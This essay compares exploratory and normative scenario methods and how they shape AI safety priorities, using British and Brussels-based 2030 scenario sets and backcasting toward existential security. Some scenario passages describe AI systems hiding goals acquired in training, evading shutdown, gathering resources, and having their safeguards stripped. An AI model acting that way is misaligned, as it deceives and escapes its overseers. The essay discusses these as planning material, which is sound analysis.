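# Normative and exploratory scenarios and how each shapes AI safety priorities

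## What exploratory and normative scenarios are

A scenario describes a possible future, usually with a story of how the world gets there. Governments, companies and researchers write scenarios to plan for conditions they cannot predict with confidence, which are common in AI policy. An *exploratory scenario* starts from the present and from uncertain driving forces, such as the pace of AI research, and describes what could happen, whether or not anyone wants it. A *normative scenario* starts from a goal and describes how people could reach it. It is called "normative" because choosing the goal is a value judgement, and people may disagree about whether that future is worth having.

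Suppose a government adviser asks, "What could AI do to us by 2030?" She will probably end up with a list of harms. Criminals use AI to shut down a power grid. A terrorist uses AI to help design a pathogen. An AI system acts against its developer's instructions and nobody manages to stop it. Millions of office workers lose their jobs within a year or two.

Now suppose she asks, "What must be true by 2030 for AI to be safe?" This time she has to name conditions: developers can tell whether a model is dangerous before they release it, regulators have the power and staff to block a release, and rival countries can check whether the others are keeping to agreed limits. Each condition can fail, so she again ends up with a list of risks, but a different one. The tests may not become good enough in time, the regulator may be unable to hire anyone who understands the models, countries may sign an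 agreement that no one can verify, and careless developers may overtake careful ones that slow down.

The lists overlap, since the AI system that nobody can stop is a large part of the reason for wanting the tests. But lost jobs are missing from the second list, because an adviser can call AI safe even if it puts people out of work. The understaffed regulator would probably not have come up under the first question, because it hurts nobody by itself.

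### Three questions about the future

Futures studies, the field that develops these methods, has never settled its vocabulary. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) found more than two dozen definitions of "scenario" alone. *Scenario types and techniques*, by Börjeson and colleagues (2006), contains a widely cited classification. They kept an older division of futures into probable, possible and preferable ones, but sorted scenarios by what the user needs to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory scenarios (they write "explorative") address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how someone can reach a specific target.

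Each category has two types, and Goeminne and Mutombo's *The Field of Scenarios* explains all six in detail. The AI examples in this table are illustrations.

| Category | Type | Question | Example from AI policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the most likely development unfolds? | The computing power of the largest AI training run in 2028 |
| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if a specified event occurs? | The supply of AI chips after a blockade of Taiwan |
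| Exploratory | External | What can happen to factors outside the planner's control? | Four worlds that differ in the speed of AI progress and in relations between the United States and China |
| Exploratory | Strategic | What can happen if the planner acts in a certain way? | The range of results if a government requires a licence for large training runs |
| Normative | Preserving | How can the planner reach the target by adjusting the present situation? | Keeping serious AI accidents rare by tightening existing audits |
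| Normative | Transforming | How can the planner reach the target when the prevailing structure blocks the change? | Getting from a race between companies to a single AI project under international supervision |

Whether a scenario is external or strategic depends on who is planning. A leading AI company decides its own training schedule, so scenarios about that schedule are strategic for the company. A ministry in a small country has no control over the schedule, so for the ministry the same scenarios are external. External scenarios deliberately leave out the planner's own policies. This lets them serve as a *policy-free baseline*, a set of futures against which the planner can test different policies and look for those that work in several of them.

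The line between preserving and transforming scenarios is harder to draw, because it depends on a judgement about the world. Two people may both want an AI industry with no catastrophic accidents. One thinks better audits and incident reports would achieve this. The other thinks competition between companies makes adequate caution impossible, so the competition has to end first. They agree on the *end state*, the future condition that a normative scenario is meant to reach or preserve, but they will write different types of scenario and recommend different work.

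Goeminne and Mutombo expect most real studies to be hybrids of these types. One example is *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014), an energy plan for the Danish Region of Zealand. Its goal was normative, for the region to run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050, but planning for it required a predictive projection. Demand was 96 petajoules in 2008 and would reach 187 by 2050 without intervention, though efficiency and savings could reduce that to 75. The region's renewable resources came to about 129. From the projection alone, a planner might build more supply, but the goal makes energy savings essential, because 129 petajoules would cover demand of 75 with room for losses but fall well short of 187.

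### Where the two methods came from

Scenario writing began in the American defence establishment. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, used scenarios to think through nuclear war. He later applied the method to civilian subjects, and in 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book of speculation about the following 33 years. Goeminne and Mutombo report that Kahn and Wiener used "scenario" only for a course of events with its decisions and turning points, and called a picture of the final state an "image of the future". Most people now use "scenario" for both.

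Businesses adopted the method soon afterwards, and the first documented case is the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Pierre Wack created Shell's approach in the 1970s, and consultants later spread it so widely that, according to Bishop and colleagues, most practitioners did not know there were any others. Exploratory scenarios come mainly from this tradition.

The idea of starting from a goal has a separate history. In 1963 the physicist Dennis Gabor wrote that "the future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented". In the longer passage, reprinted in TechRadar's *The best way to predict the future is to invent it*, he argued that inventions kept widening the range of possible futures, "for good or for evil", which gives people more to choose from but also makes prediction harder. The design writer Don Norman objects in *You can't predict the future by inventing it* that inventors can't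 foresee the long-term effects of their inventions either. His objection is fair, and it also applies to normative planning, because people can reach the state they aimed for and find that it has consequences they never considered. Goals can still be useful, since people can choose one without predicting everything that follows from it.

Erich Jantsch turned the contrast into a method in *Technological forecasting in perspective* (1967), a survey for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that distinguished exploratory from normative forecasting. According to Damsø and colleagues, he argued that planners should use normative forecasting to set goals for technology, as the Apollo space programme had done. The terms caught on quickly, and by 1969 Edward Roberts of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had published a critical appraisal of both, *Exploratory and normative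 technological forecasting*. Both terms then described kinds of forecasting, which has probably contributed to later confusion between scenarios and forecasts.

The working-backward version came out of a dispute over American energy policy. Lovins (1976), in *Energy Strategy*, compared two paths that the United States could follow over the next 50 years. The "hard" path extended the recent past, with more coal, more oil, and 450 to 800 nuclear reactors by 2000. Most official projections had national energy use rising from about 75 quadrillion British thermal units (quads) a year to between 130 and 170 by 2000. Lovins's "soft" path started from a country that would meet virtually all its energy needs from renewable sources by 2025, and it required only about 95 quads in 2000. He complained that the hard path's approach "peers myopically forward, one power station at a time". The soft path's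 approach, he wrote, "works backward from a strategic goal", and so reveals options that nobody would notice while moving forward step by step.

It also turned up different obstacles, such as building codes, which an analyst who extrapolates electricity demand has no reason to think about. Lovins expected the hard path to run into physical and financial problems, including a changing climate, enormous capital costs and dependence on a few unproven technologies. The obstacles to using energy efficiently, which the soft path required, were mostly institutional. He listed more than 3,000 conflicting building codes, fees that rewarded engineers for installing expensive equipment, and householders who could not borrow as cheaply as power companies.

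This was advocacy as well as method. Lovins represented Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, and he attributed the forward-looking approach to his opponents. Some of what he criticised was just poor forecasting. Official demand forecasts from as late as 1972 had ignored the effect of prices on consumption, and a competent forecaster could have fixed that without working backward from a desired future.

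John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the approach *backcasting*, which means fixing a desired end state and then working backward to find the steps and conditions that would lead to it. His *Energy backcasting* (1982) credited Lovins's work and proposed that analysts set policy goals first and then determine how to meet them. Researchers in Sweden were developing a somewhat different version at about the same time. By *Futures under glass* (1990), Robinson was recommending the method for environment and development problems in general, over horizons of 20 to 100 years. Horizons of that length made sense because power stations and housing stock last for decades. An AI planner who picks 2030 has about four years, and it is not obvious how much of the method still works over such a short period.

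### Scenarios and forecasts

An exploratory scenario describes one path through a range of possibilities. Unlike a forecast, which estimates how likely something is or at least identifies the most likely outcome, it has no probability attached unless somebody adds one. Any single path described in much detail is improbable. Suppose a story about AI has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. Adding an eleventh step can only lower that figure or leave it unchanged, because two things are never more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all.

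A very improbable story can still illustrate a fairly likely kind of event. The probability that a developer loses control of an AI system by 2030, for example, is the combined probability of every path to that outcome, including paths nobody has written down. It is also a mistake to give each scenario in a set of four a 25% chance. The four may not cover everything that could happen, and their authors may have picked them because they differ from one another, without considering how likely they are.

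Goeminne and Mutombo describe a scheme by the French researchers Michel Godet and Fabrice Roubelat in which some desirable futures are not realizable, meaning that they are no longer possible once the planner accounts for constraints. A normative scenario can therefore describe an attractive way for countries to agree to limit AI without showing that they can. The chance of an agreement also depends partly on whether anyone tries to reach one, which makes it harder to forecast from the outside.

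People confuse exploratory scenarios with predictive ones more often than they confuse either with normative scenarios. Exploratory and predictive scenarios both run forward from the present, and they can look identical on the page. A month-by-month story about an AI company reads the same whether it describes what could happen or what its authors most expect. *AI 2027* offered its narrative in 2025 as a best guess, which makes it predictive. Inconsistent usage adds to the confusion. Kahn and Wiener would have refused to call a prediction a scenario, while Börjeson and colleagues include predictions only because so many practitioners already use the word that way. The phrase *predictive scenario* is best kept for an account of what its authors think most likely, and "scenario forecast" means the same thing.

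The confusion has done damage before. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems, published *The Limits to Growth*, which drew on a computer model of population, production, resources and pollution. Work on futures then declined for some years. Goeminne and Mutombo attribute this partly to a belief that the model's prediction had been wrong. They argue that readers had largely misunderstood the model's purpose, which was to show where existing trends led if nothing profound changed. Readers were only partly to blame, because a description of where we are heading unless we change course is easy to mistake for a prediction.

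Predictive and exploratory scenarios differ in what counts as failure. A predictive scenario was wrong, or at least unlucky, if events go differently. An exploratory set fails when something important happens that none of its scenarios prepared anyone for. Some sets that look exploratory are therefore weak from the start because, as Goeminne and Mutombo note, many supposedly alternative futures are only small variations on the expected one.

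### From scenarios to priorities

An *AI safety priority* here means a claim on limited money, staff or political attention. Because these resources are limited, institutions have to choose even among risks that almost everyone will agree are serious, such as engineered pathogens, runaway AI systems and mass unemployment. A government institute with 40 specialists who can test AI models, for example, has to decide how many of them work on pathogens, which leaves fewer for everything else.

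Exploratory work usually informs such decisions through *threat models*. A threat model, a term from computer security, describes a harm and how it would come about. The worry that AI could cause a pandemic becomes a threat model when someone specifies who would want the pathogen, which step they cannot manage today, how an AI system would help them with that step, and what would have to go wrong for nobody to notice. Money or staff could go toward addressing any of these points.

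The normative counterpart is a *theory of victory*, a term from military strategy. It describes a desired outcome for AI and how people would reach it. In one such theory, the leading countries might agree to halt the most dangerous kinds of AI development and inspect each other's data centres. In another, a careful company might stay ahead of its rivals and use its lead to solve the safety problems. Supporters of the first theory will want to fund inspection technology, while supporters of the second may consider it a side issue and fund research at the company instead.

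*Salience* is how prominent a risk looks to planners, as distinct from how probable or severe it is. An official who has just read 40 pages about an engineered pandemic will have that risk in mind at the next budget meeting, even though reading about it did not make it more probable. A regulator's trouble hiring people who understand AI models may be much more likely, but she will probably see it only as a line in a staffing report, which makes it less salient.

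## Building exploratory scenarios of AI

Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science, has produced two sets of exploratory AI scenarios looking ahead to 2030, and it documented its method in enough detail for an outsider to follow. Officials wrote the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. The second, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out in June 2026. The office intended both sets for any department whose plans AI might disrupt.

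### From a question to five scenarios

Building an exploratory scenario starts with a question and a date. The Government Office for Science, for example, asked how *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models, could develop by 2030 and what that would mean for Britain.

A forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, needs to specify what counts as arrival. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when people widely use it, and when it later changes society measurably. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects little effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be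 right. An official worried about pathogens needs the earliest date, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it.

Next, the planner lists driving forces. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and identified 27 uncertain ones, including whether AI systems could improve themselves, how much computing power developers could get, what the public would think of AI, and how much global conflict there would be. It treated a few other forces as fairly certain, such as continued improvement in the best models, and assumed them in every scenario, so they do not distinguish one scenario from another.

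A *critical uncertainty* is a driving force that greatly affects the outcome and whose course is unknown. The office grouped its 27 items into five of these: capability, access (who controls AI systems and who can use them), safety, level of use, and global cooperation. For each one, it described two extremes that seemed plausible for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI systems would respond to requests under human oversight and improve gradually. At the high end, they would act without human input, set their own goals and improve themselves. The office admitted that this two-way split was unrealistic, but using only two extremes for each uncertainty limited the possibilities to 2^5, or 32, combinations.

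Thirty-two scenarios were too many for anyone to read, so consistency checks cut the number to 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. These five were then developed into narratives, with each uncertainty scored from 1 to 5 to restore intermediate values. In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, powerful open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents. In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, technology companies control capable but narrow systems, and automation provokes a public backlash. In *AI "Wild West"*, many actors, including authoritarian states, control many moderately capable systems. In *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*, a very general system spreads through the economy although nobody can evaluate everything it might do. In *AI Disappoints*, progress is slower than investors had hoped.

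The last step is to draw implications. A department can take one of its policies through each scenario and look for where it fails, which the office calls stress-testing. It can also look for a *robust action*, one that does acceptably well in all or most of the futures considered. The office named three areas where it thought governments would have little reason to regret acting: reducing bias in models, teaching people to use AI safely, and strengthening international collaboration. These are hard to dispute, and the office could probably have identified them without considering 32 combinations. Stress-testing seems more valuable for a specific proposal that could fail.

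### How morphological analysis removes a combination

The consistency check used *morphological analysis*, in which analysts break a problem into a few variables, list the possible values of each, and look for pairs of values that cannot occur together. A pair is easier to judge than a whole scenario, and one impossible pair rules out every scenario that contains it.

Suppose the experts decide that AI systems which only respond to requests could not become part of most daily activities by 2030. That rules out combining low capability with high use. This pair fixes two of the five uncertainties and leaves three free, so excluding it removes 2^3, or eight, of the 32 combinations. Suppose the experts also rule out unsafe AI with high global cooperation, because cooperating countries would have agreed on safety standards. Eight combinations contain this second pair, but two of them also contain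 the first pair and were already removed. In total, the two exclusions remove 14 combinations and leave 18.

The second exclusion would be a mistake. The Government Office for Science noted in its 2026 update that poor security could push countries to cooperate, and in one of its new scenarios, dangerous incidents lead to shared standards. A grid of end states doesn't show the order of events, so a pair that looks contradictory, such as poor security and international cooperation, may describe countries that have begun to cooperate but have not yet fixed their security.

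A tendency for two outcomes not to occur together is also a poor reason to exclude their combination. The experts consulted in 2023 thought that safe AI fitted best with high cooperation, yet the scenario *AI Disrupts the Workforce* has a 5 for safety and a 1 for cooperation. The Government Office for Science aimed to eliminate only combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent, which leaves room for unusual ones.

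The method saves more work as the number of uncertainties grows. Five two-way uncertainties produce 40 pairs but only 32 combinations, so the only gain is that each judgement is easier. Nine produce 144 pairs and 512 combinations, so checking pairs is much quicker.

### The June 2026 scenarios

When the Government Office for Science returned to the subject, it rewrote all its scenarios but kept its five uncertainties largely as they were. The main change to the uncertainties was to add a sixth by separating job displacement from the use of AI, since people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. The office also renamed safety "security", which covers both whether AI systems stay under human control and how much damage criminals and hostile states do with them. The scores run from 1 to 5 within the range the office considered plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means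 systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

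These scores are rough judgements. For example, Slow Burn gets a 3 for access in its narrative but a 2 in an annex comparing the old and new sets.

The first four scenarios work best as two pairs. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028 and AI systems end up with about the same abilities. Defenders mostly keep up with attackers in Slow Burn, but attackers generally outpace them in Open Frontier. There, *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, have nearly caught up with closed models, whose weights companies keep private, and users can strip out the safeguards. Since the two scenarios have similar AI capabilities, a planner can compare them to see how much of the harm comes from other factors.

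The second pair of scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, makes a similar comparison for jobs. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, new jobs appear, and overall unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, companies replace their staff, only half of the displaced workers find new work, and unemployment rises to recession levels.

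In Take-Off, which is not paired with another scenario, AI systems automate AI research, and from 2029 the best of them outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading system has developed its own goals during training and hides them. Warnings emerge, but an arms race between the United States and China gives officials a reason to dismiss them.

The office chose not to estimate how likely each scenario is, and it included no new UK policy in any of them. It expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios, or to start in one and move into another.

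### Which risks the 2026 set puts forward

The table below counts the scenarios in which each risk appears by 2030. It leaves out the more speculative remarks about 2040 that follow each narrative.

| Risk | Scenarios | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use of AI, such as cyberattacks | 5 | All, though defences contain most of it in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth |
| Unhealthy dependence on AI, at work or in private life | 4 | All except Open Frontier |
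| Loss of autonomy or influence for countries that do not lead in AI | 3 | Open Frontier, Transformation Economy, Take-Off |
| AI systems escaping human control | 2 | Open Frontier, Take-Off |
| Unemployment at or above recession levels | 2 | Transformation Economy, Take-Off |
| Extreme concentration of AI in a few hands | 2 | Transformation Economy, Take-Off |
| Misuse of AI's scientific abilities, for example to make weapons | 2 | Open Frontier, Take-Off, in both cases as a possibility |
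| AI-generated content disrupting elections or diplomacy | 2 | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| AI raising the danger of international conflict | 2 | Open Frontier, Take-Off |
| A fall in the value of AI companies | 2 | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Countries evading agreed safety standards | 1 | Augmented Growth, as a growing suspicion |

Ranking risks by these numbers would misuse the set, because a count of two out of five does not mean a 40% chance and does not reflect severity. It would put cybersecurity first and give runaway AI the same priority as a stock market correction. The Government Office for Science itself warned that without government intervention AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential" harm, and it listed systems operating outside human control among the causes.

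Which scenarios a risk appears in can be more informative than how many. AI systems escape human control in Take-Off, as one would expect, but also in Open Frontier, where progress has slowed and operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown. Doubting that AI will advance quickly is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the risk. Evasion of safety standards appears in only one scenario because countries have to agree on standards before they can evade them.

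### How the 2023 set has held up

The 2023 scenarios describe 2030, so a final verdict has to wait. By late 2026, though, several of their assumptions had met some evidence.

The forces that the Government Office for Science treated as fairly certain have developed as it expected. The best models kept improving, a few companies stayed in front, and malicious use grew. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI had automated 80 to 90% of the work. The office also correctly expected little international cooperation. None of its 2023 scenarios scored above 3 for cooperation, and by 2026 it described international cooperation on AI as increasingly fragmented. Britain itself and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 AI summit.

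The office's record on open models is mixed. It treated access as a critical uncertainty and gave two of its five scenarios the maximum score for it. This was sensible, since open-weight models were only about three months behind the best closed ones by the time of the update. But its 2023 examples of open models that might matter were Falcon and Mistral, from Abu Dhabi and Paris. China became the leader in open-weight AI after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025.

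The 2023 scenarios were most clearly wrong at the low end of capability. The Government Office for Science thought it plausible that AI systems in 2030 would still be limited to "call and response", but by 2026 they were planning and carrying out long tasks with little human intervention. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of software tasks that the best models can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to figures the office cites, this length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. Software suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the results, but the old low extreme is out of date even allowing for that. A department that had tested its plans against *AI Disappoints* had partly tested them against a future that could no longer happen. The update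 replaced that scenario with *Slow Burn*, on the grounds that AI was now unlikely to disappoint conclusively.

Evidence on *AI Disrupts the Workforce* was still inconclusive in June 2026. Hiring had slowed more sharply for entry-level jobs and for jobs more exposed to AI, but researchers had little robust evidence that AI was the cause.

Some of the revisions corrected the scenarios themselves. *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge* had a safety score of 4 out of 5, which didn't fit its name. Its successor, *Take-Off*, has a 1.

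The list of uncertainties held up better than the scenarios built from it, since the office kept nearly all of the list and replaced one scenario outright. This is weaker evidence that the list was good than it seems, because "capability" and "global cooperation" are so broad that it is hard to imagine them becoming irrelevant. Much of the information also comes from the office's own update, and organisations tend to judge their earlier work generously.

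### The Centre for Future Generations scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, finished the five scenarios of *The future of AI* in April 2025 and gave each one two endings. It used morphological analysis too, but it documented some of its exclusions, so outsiders can argue with them.

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI. It cut them to nine by removing those too early or too late in the chain of cause and effect. It removed public backlash because backlash acts mainly through other parameters, for example by making a treaty more likely. It removed job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. The British scenarios cast doubt on the decision to remove job losses, because Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but very different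 levels of unemployment.

Each of the nine remaining parameters is a yes-or-no statement, usually with a threshold. AI counts as having automated AI research, for instance, if it can make the whole research process at least three times faster. Nine such statements give 2^9, or 512, combinations, and the team removed many of them by looking at pairs and triplets. Three of its exclusions deserve a closer look:

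- The team ruled out an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments in a world where AI had not automated AI research. It reasoned that AI would not become a national security priority without the very fast progress that automation would bring. This one rule removes 128 combinations, and it is debatable, because governments can race towards something that they only expect to be possible.
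- It ruled out worlds without a treaty in which one developer leads all others by at least a year while America's lead over China is less than a year. Those two conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American. If the leader is Chinese, both can be true under the Centre's written definitions, so the rule also discards a future in which China is far ahead.
- It left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse. The team said that this was not because the combination was unlikely, but because misuse was more relevant to policymakers. That is reasonable when the aim is to find problems. It also means that open models may look more dangerous in the finished set than the authors believe them to be.

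After these exclusions, the team grouped what was left into about ten storylines and revised them with help from 20 outside experts. The five resulting scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. They differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates or several compete.

The paired endings show which event determines how the story ends. In Plateau, developers run short of good training data, and in 2027 the leading company stakes everything on one enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and people gradually adapt to cheap and useful tools. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable open-weight model, and a research group finds a way around that model's safeguards. Hackers then overwhelm small companies and local governments. A regulator reading both would learn to watch for a large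 jump in capability followed quickly by an open release.

Like *AI Disappoints*, *Plateau* has not matched events. It describes progress levelling off by late 2026, and progress has not levelled off.

The outside experts also changed the Arms Race scenario. The Centre for Future Generations had first assumed that escalating competition would lead to acute conflict, but some experts expected governments to be more careful and settle into a long rivalry, so the team wrote both endings. *Role-play exercises*, or wargames, are another way to examine such assumptions. Participants play governments or companies, an organiser describes a situation, and each team's decisions change the situation for the others. Because no single author controls what happens, the exercise can produce reactions that a writer would not have thought of. There is little evidence on what such exercises contribute to AI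 planning. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had. This is a good reason to settle definitions before making recommendations, but it is weak evidence of what governments would do in a real crisis, when the people deciding have something to lose.

### Choosing scenarios for diversity or for likelihood

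Both teams chose scenarios that differed from one another and declined to say how likely each was. *AI 2027* instead describes the future its authors most expected.

The argument for using diverse scenarios is that nobody can forecast AI well enough to rely on one future. Sarma and colleagues describe surveys that asked AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later. In the later survey, the median answer to a related question, about the full automation of labour, was 2116. A planner who prepares only for the most likely future is exposed to any error in the forecast behind it. Sarma and colleagues recommend copying defence planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. On this view, a scenario is worth including if it is plausible, consequential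 and difficult to handle, particularly if nobody has prepared for it.

I expect most budget officials to find a set of scenarios without likelihoods unsatisfying, and they have a point. Suppose a monitoring system costs £10 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage in a future like Take-Off, but would be useless in any other. It is worth buying if the chance of such a future is above 1%, which is the cost divided by the damage prevented. The official does not need to know whether the chance is 10% or 30%, but she needs some reason to think it is above 1%, and the scenarios do not give her one.

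A larger set of scenarios covers more possibilities but asks more of its readers. The Centre for Future Generations aimed for no more than ten storylines to avoid overwhelming them. Users may cut the number further. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set, it kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and treated highly capable AI as a given. This choice makes sense because the department wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI. But it dropped both scenarios in which progress slows, which are the ones that would reveal whether a plan depends on automation arriving on time. One of them, Open Frontier, is also relevant to hospitals because it involves frequent cyberattacks that disrupt critical infrastructure.

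### What a policy-free baseline can and cannot show

The British scenarios are a policy-free baseline because they leave out new action by the government that will use them. Suppose Britain is considering a licence for large AI training runs. In Transformation Economy, two American companies develop the leading systems, so officials would know whom to license, although they might have little power over either company. In Open Frontier, there are many developers and Western rules have little influence over the leading Chinese systems, so the licence would probably achieve much less. Officials can compare the licence's effects in the two scenarios because neither already includes it.

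The baseline assumes that the government does nothing before 2030, which the Government Office for Science itself called "implausible". In 2023 the office also deliberately excluded any largely benign scenario, because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require intervention. Anyone who reads the set as a prediction will therefore expect too much harm. The office added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026, partly to make the set more balanced.

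The baseline also cannot show how the world would respond to a policy. A strict licensing requirement might persuade some developers to move abroad or release their models openly, pushing the world from something like Transformation Economy towards Open Frontier. Planners have to work out such responses separately, along with whether Parliament would pass the requirement and whether a regulator could enforce it.

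The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, let policy vary across its scenarios. One of its nine parameters is a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, to restrict the most dangerous AI development. This allows the Centre to explore what could still go wrong in a world with such an agreement. Measuring the agreement's effect is harder because the scenarios also differ in many other ways.

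Even the British baseline includes some British policy. The rule allows other governments to act, and they do in all five scenarios. But in Augmented Growth, the countries that establish shared safety standards include the members of Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain. A department would therefore struggle to use this scenario to test whether Britain should adopt such standards, because in it Britain apparently already has.

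## Working backward from a desired outcome for AI

The British scenarios deliberately leave out new policy, whereas backcasting focuses on it. The planner asks what must be in place shortly before the future she wants, then repeats the question for each earlier step until she reaches one that someone could start this year. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, divide the work into four stages: define the problem, describe a desirable future, trace a path to it from the present, and choose actions that would start the world along that path.

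New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises planners to first explore a range of possible futures in a separate exercise. Otherwise, the future they want may be little more than a projection of the present.

### Stating the goal and its constraints

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on risks from AI, has proposed *existential security* as a goal for AI policy, along with a set of tests for any theory of victory. Existential security is a condition in which the risk of AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that people can decide carefully what to do next.

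Convergence Analysis thinks a goal is easier to plan for than a list of dangers. Similarly, beginners at chess often learn one arrangement of pieces that they can set up almost regardless of what the opponent does, because that is easier than learning to avoid every trap. A shared goal may also stop people from working against each other. For example, someone worried about a few companies controlling AI might campaign for open-weight models, making it harder for others to keep AI from terrorists. The chess comparison makes planning for AI look easier than it is, though, because chess players know what every piece can do, while AI planners do not know what AI systems will be able to do in three years.

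The tests constrain the plan. An end state passes if it keeps existential risk negligible for a very long time and leaves people's options open. This rules out both a secure world dictatorship and a mediocre future that nobody can change. A strategy passes if it is plausible and people can act on it. Persuading every major AI company to stop immediately and voluntarily is not plausible. An unforeseen technical barrier might halt progress, but nobody can act on that hope. The whole theory should also work in every plausible scenario, so it may have to be conditional, with one end state for slow AI progress and another for fast progress.

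### Turning the goal into a yearly limit

Planners have to put a number on "negligible" risk before they can plan for it. If the yearly risk p is constant and independent from year to year, the total risk over n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A yearly risk of 1% therefore gives a total risk of about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99^100). Keeping the century's total below 1% means holding the yearly risk to about 0.01%, a hundred times lower.

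| Yearly risk | Total over 100 years | Expected time to failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 63% | 100 years |
| 0.2% | 18% | 500 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10,000 years |

Convergence Analysis asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. The lower part of that range is surprisingly lax, since an expected time of 500 years leaves an 18% chance of catastrophe in the first century.

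If ten developers run systems that could cause a catastrophe and contribute equally to the risk, the stricter limit of 0.01% a year requires each to stay below about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Experience could not confirm that they had, because it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the total yearly risk was below the limit. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a much better understanding of how AI systems work. Alternatively, the planner could choose an end state in which hardly anyone operates dangerous systems.

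Nuclear deterrence shows why a long period without catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Convergence Analysis does not count mutually assured destruction as existential security, because it depends on governments behaving rationally. Even if the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 81 years since 1945 would have been 44%.

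The group also rejects managing AI risk from year to year, arguing that any non-negligible risk makes catastrophe all but certain eventually. That is true if the risk stays constant, but not if it keeps falling. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds about 2%. If it halves every ten years, the limit is about 18%. Continual risk management could therefore meet the goal if safety improved fast enough, and a planner could include the required rate of improvement in the end state.

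### Three candidate end states

Convergence Analysis describes three theories of victory and does not choose between them.

| End state | Route | Main difficulties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium: nobody develops AI beyond a set limit | Countries agree on the limit and control access to computing power | Every capable country has reasons to defect, and enforcement must last indefinitely |
| AI leviathan: one well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, stops anyone else from building dangerous AI | The first developer imposes it, or several set it up together | Mistakes in its design could be permanent, and nobody has settled whose interests it would serve |
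| Defensive acceleration: protective uses of AI stay ahead of harmful ones | Governments fund defensive technology and restrict offensive technology | Companies follow profit, and it is often unclear in advance which technologies favour defence |

The moratorium is the easiest of these to understand, and it would leave a lot of AI in use. Keep The Future Human, one such proposal, would still allow narrow systems, passive question-answering systems and even general systems at human level. Convergence Analysis writes that a successful moratorium would guarantee security, but the main uncertainty is whether it would succeed. A ban with a 0.5% chance of collapsing each year has about a 39% chance of collapsing within a century, although a collapse need not end in catastrophe. The precedents are also mixed, since countries have done fairly well at stopping the spread of nuclear weapons but less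 well at giving them up.

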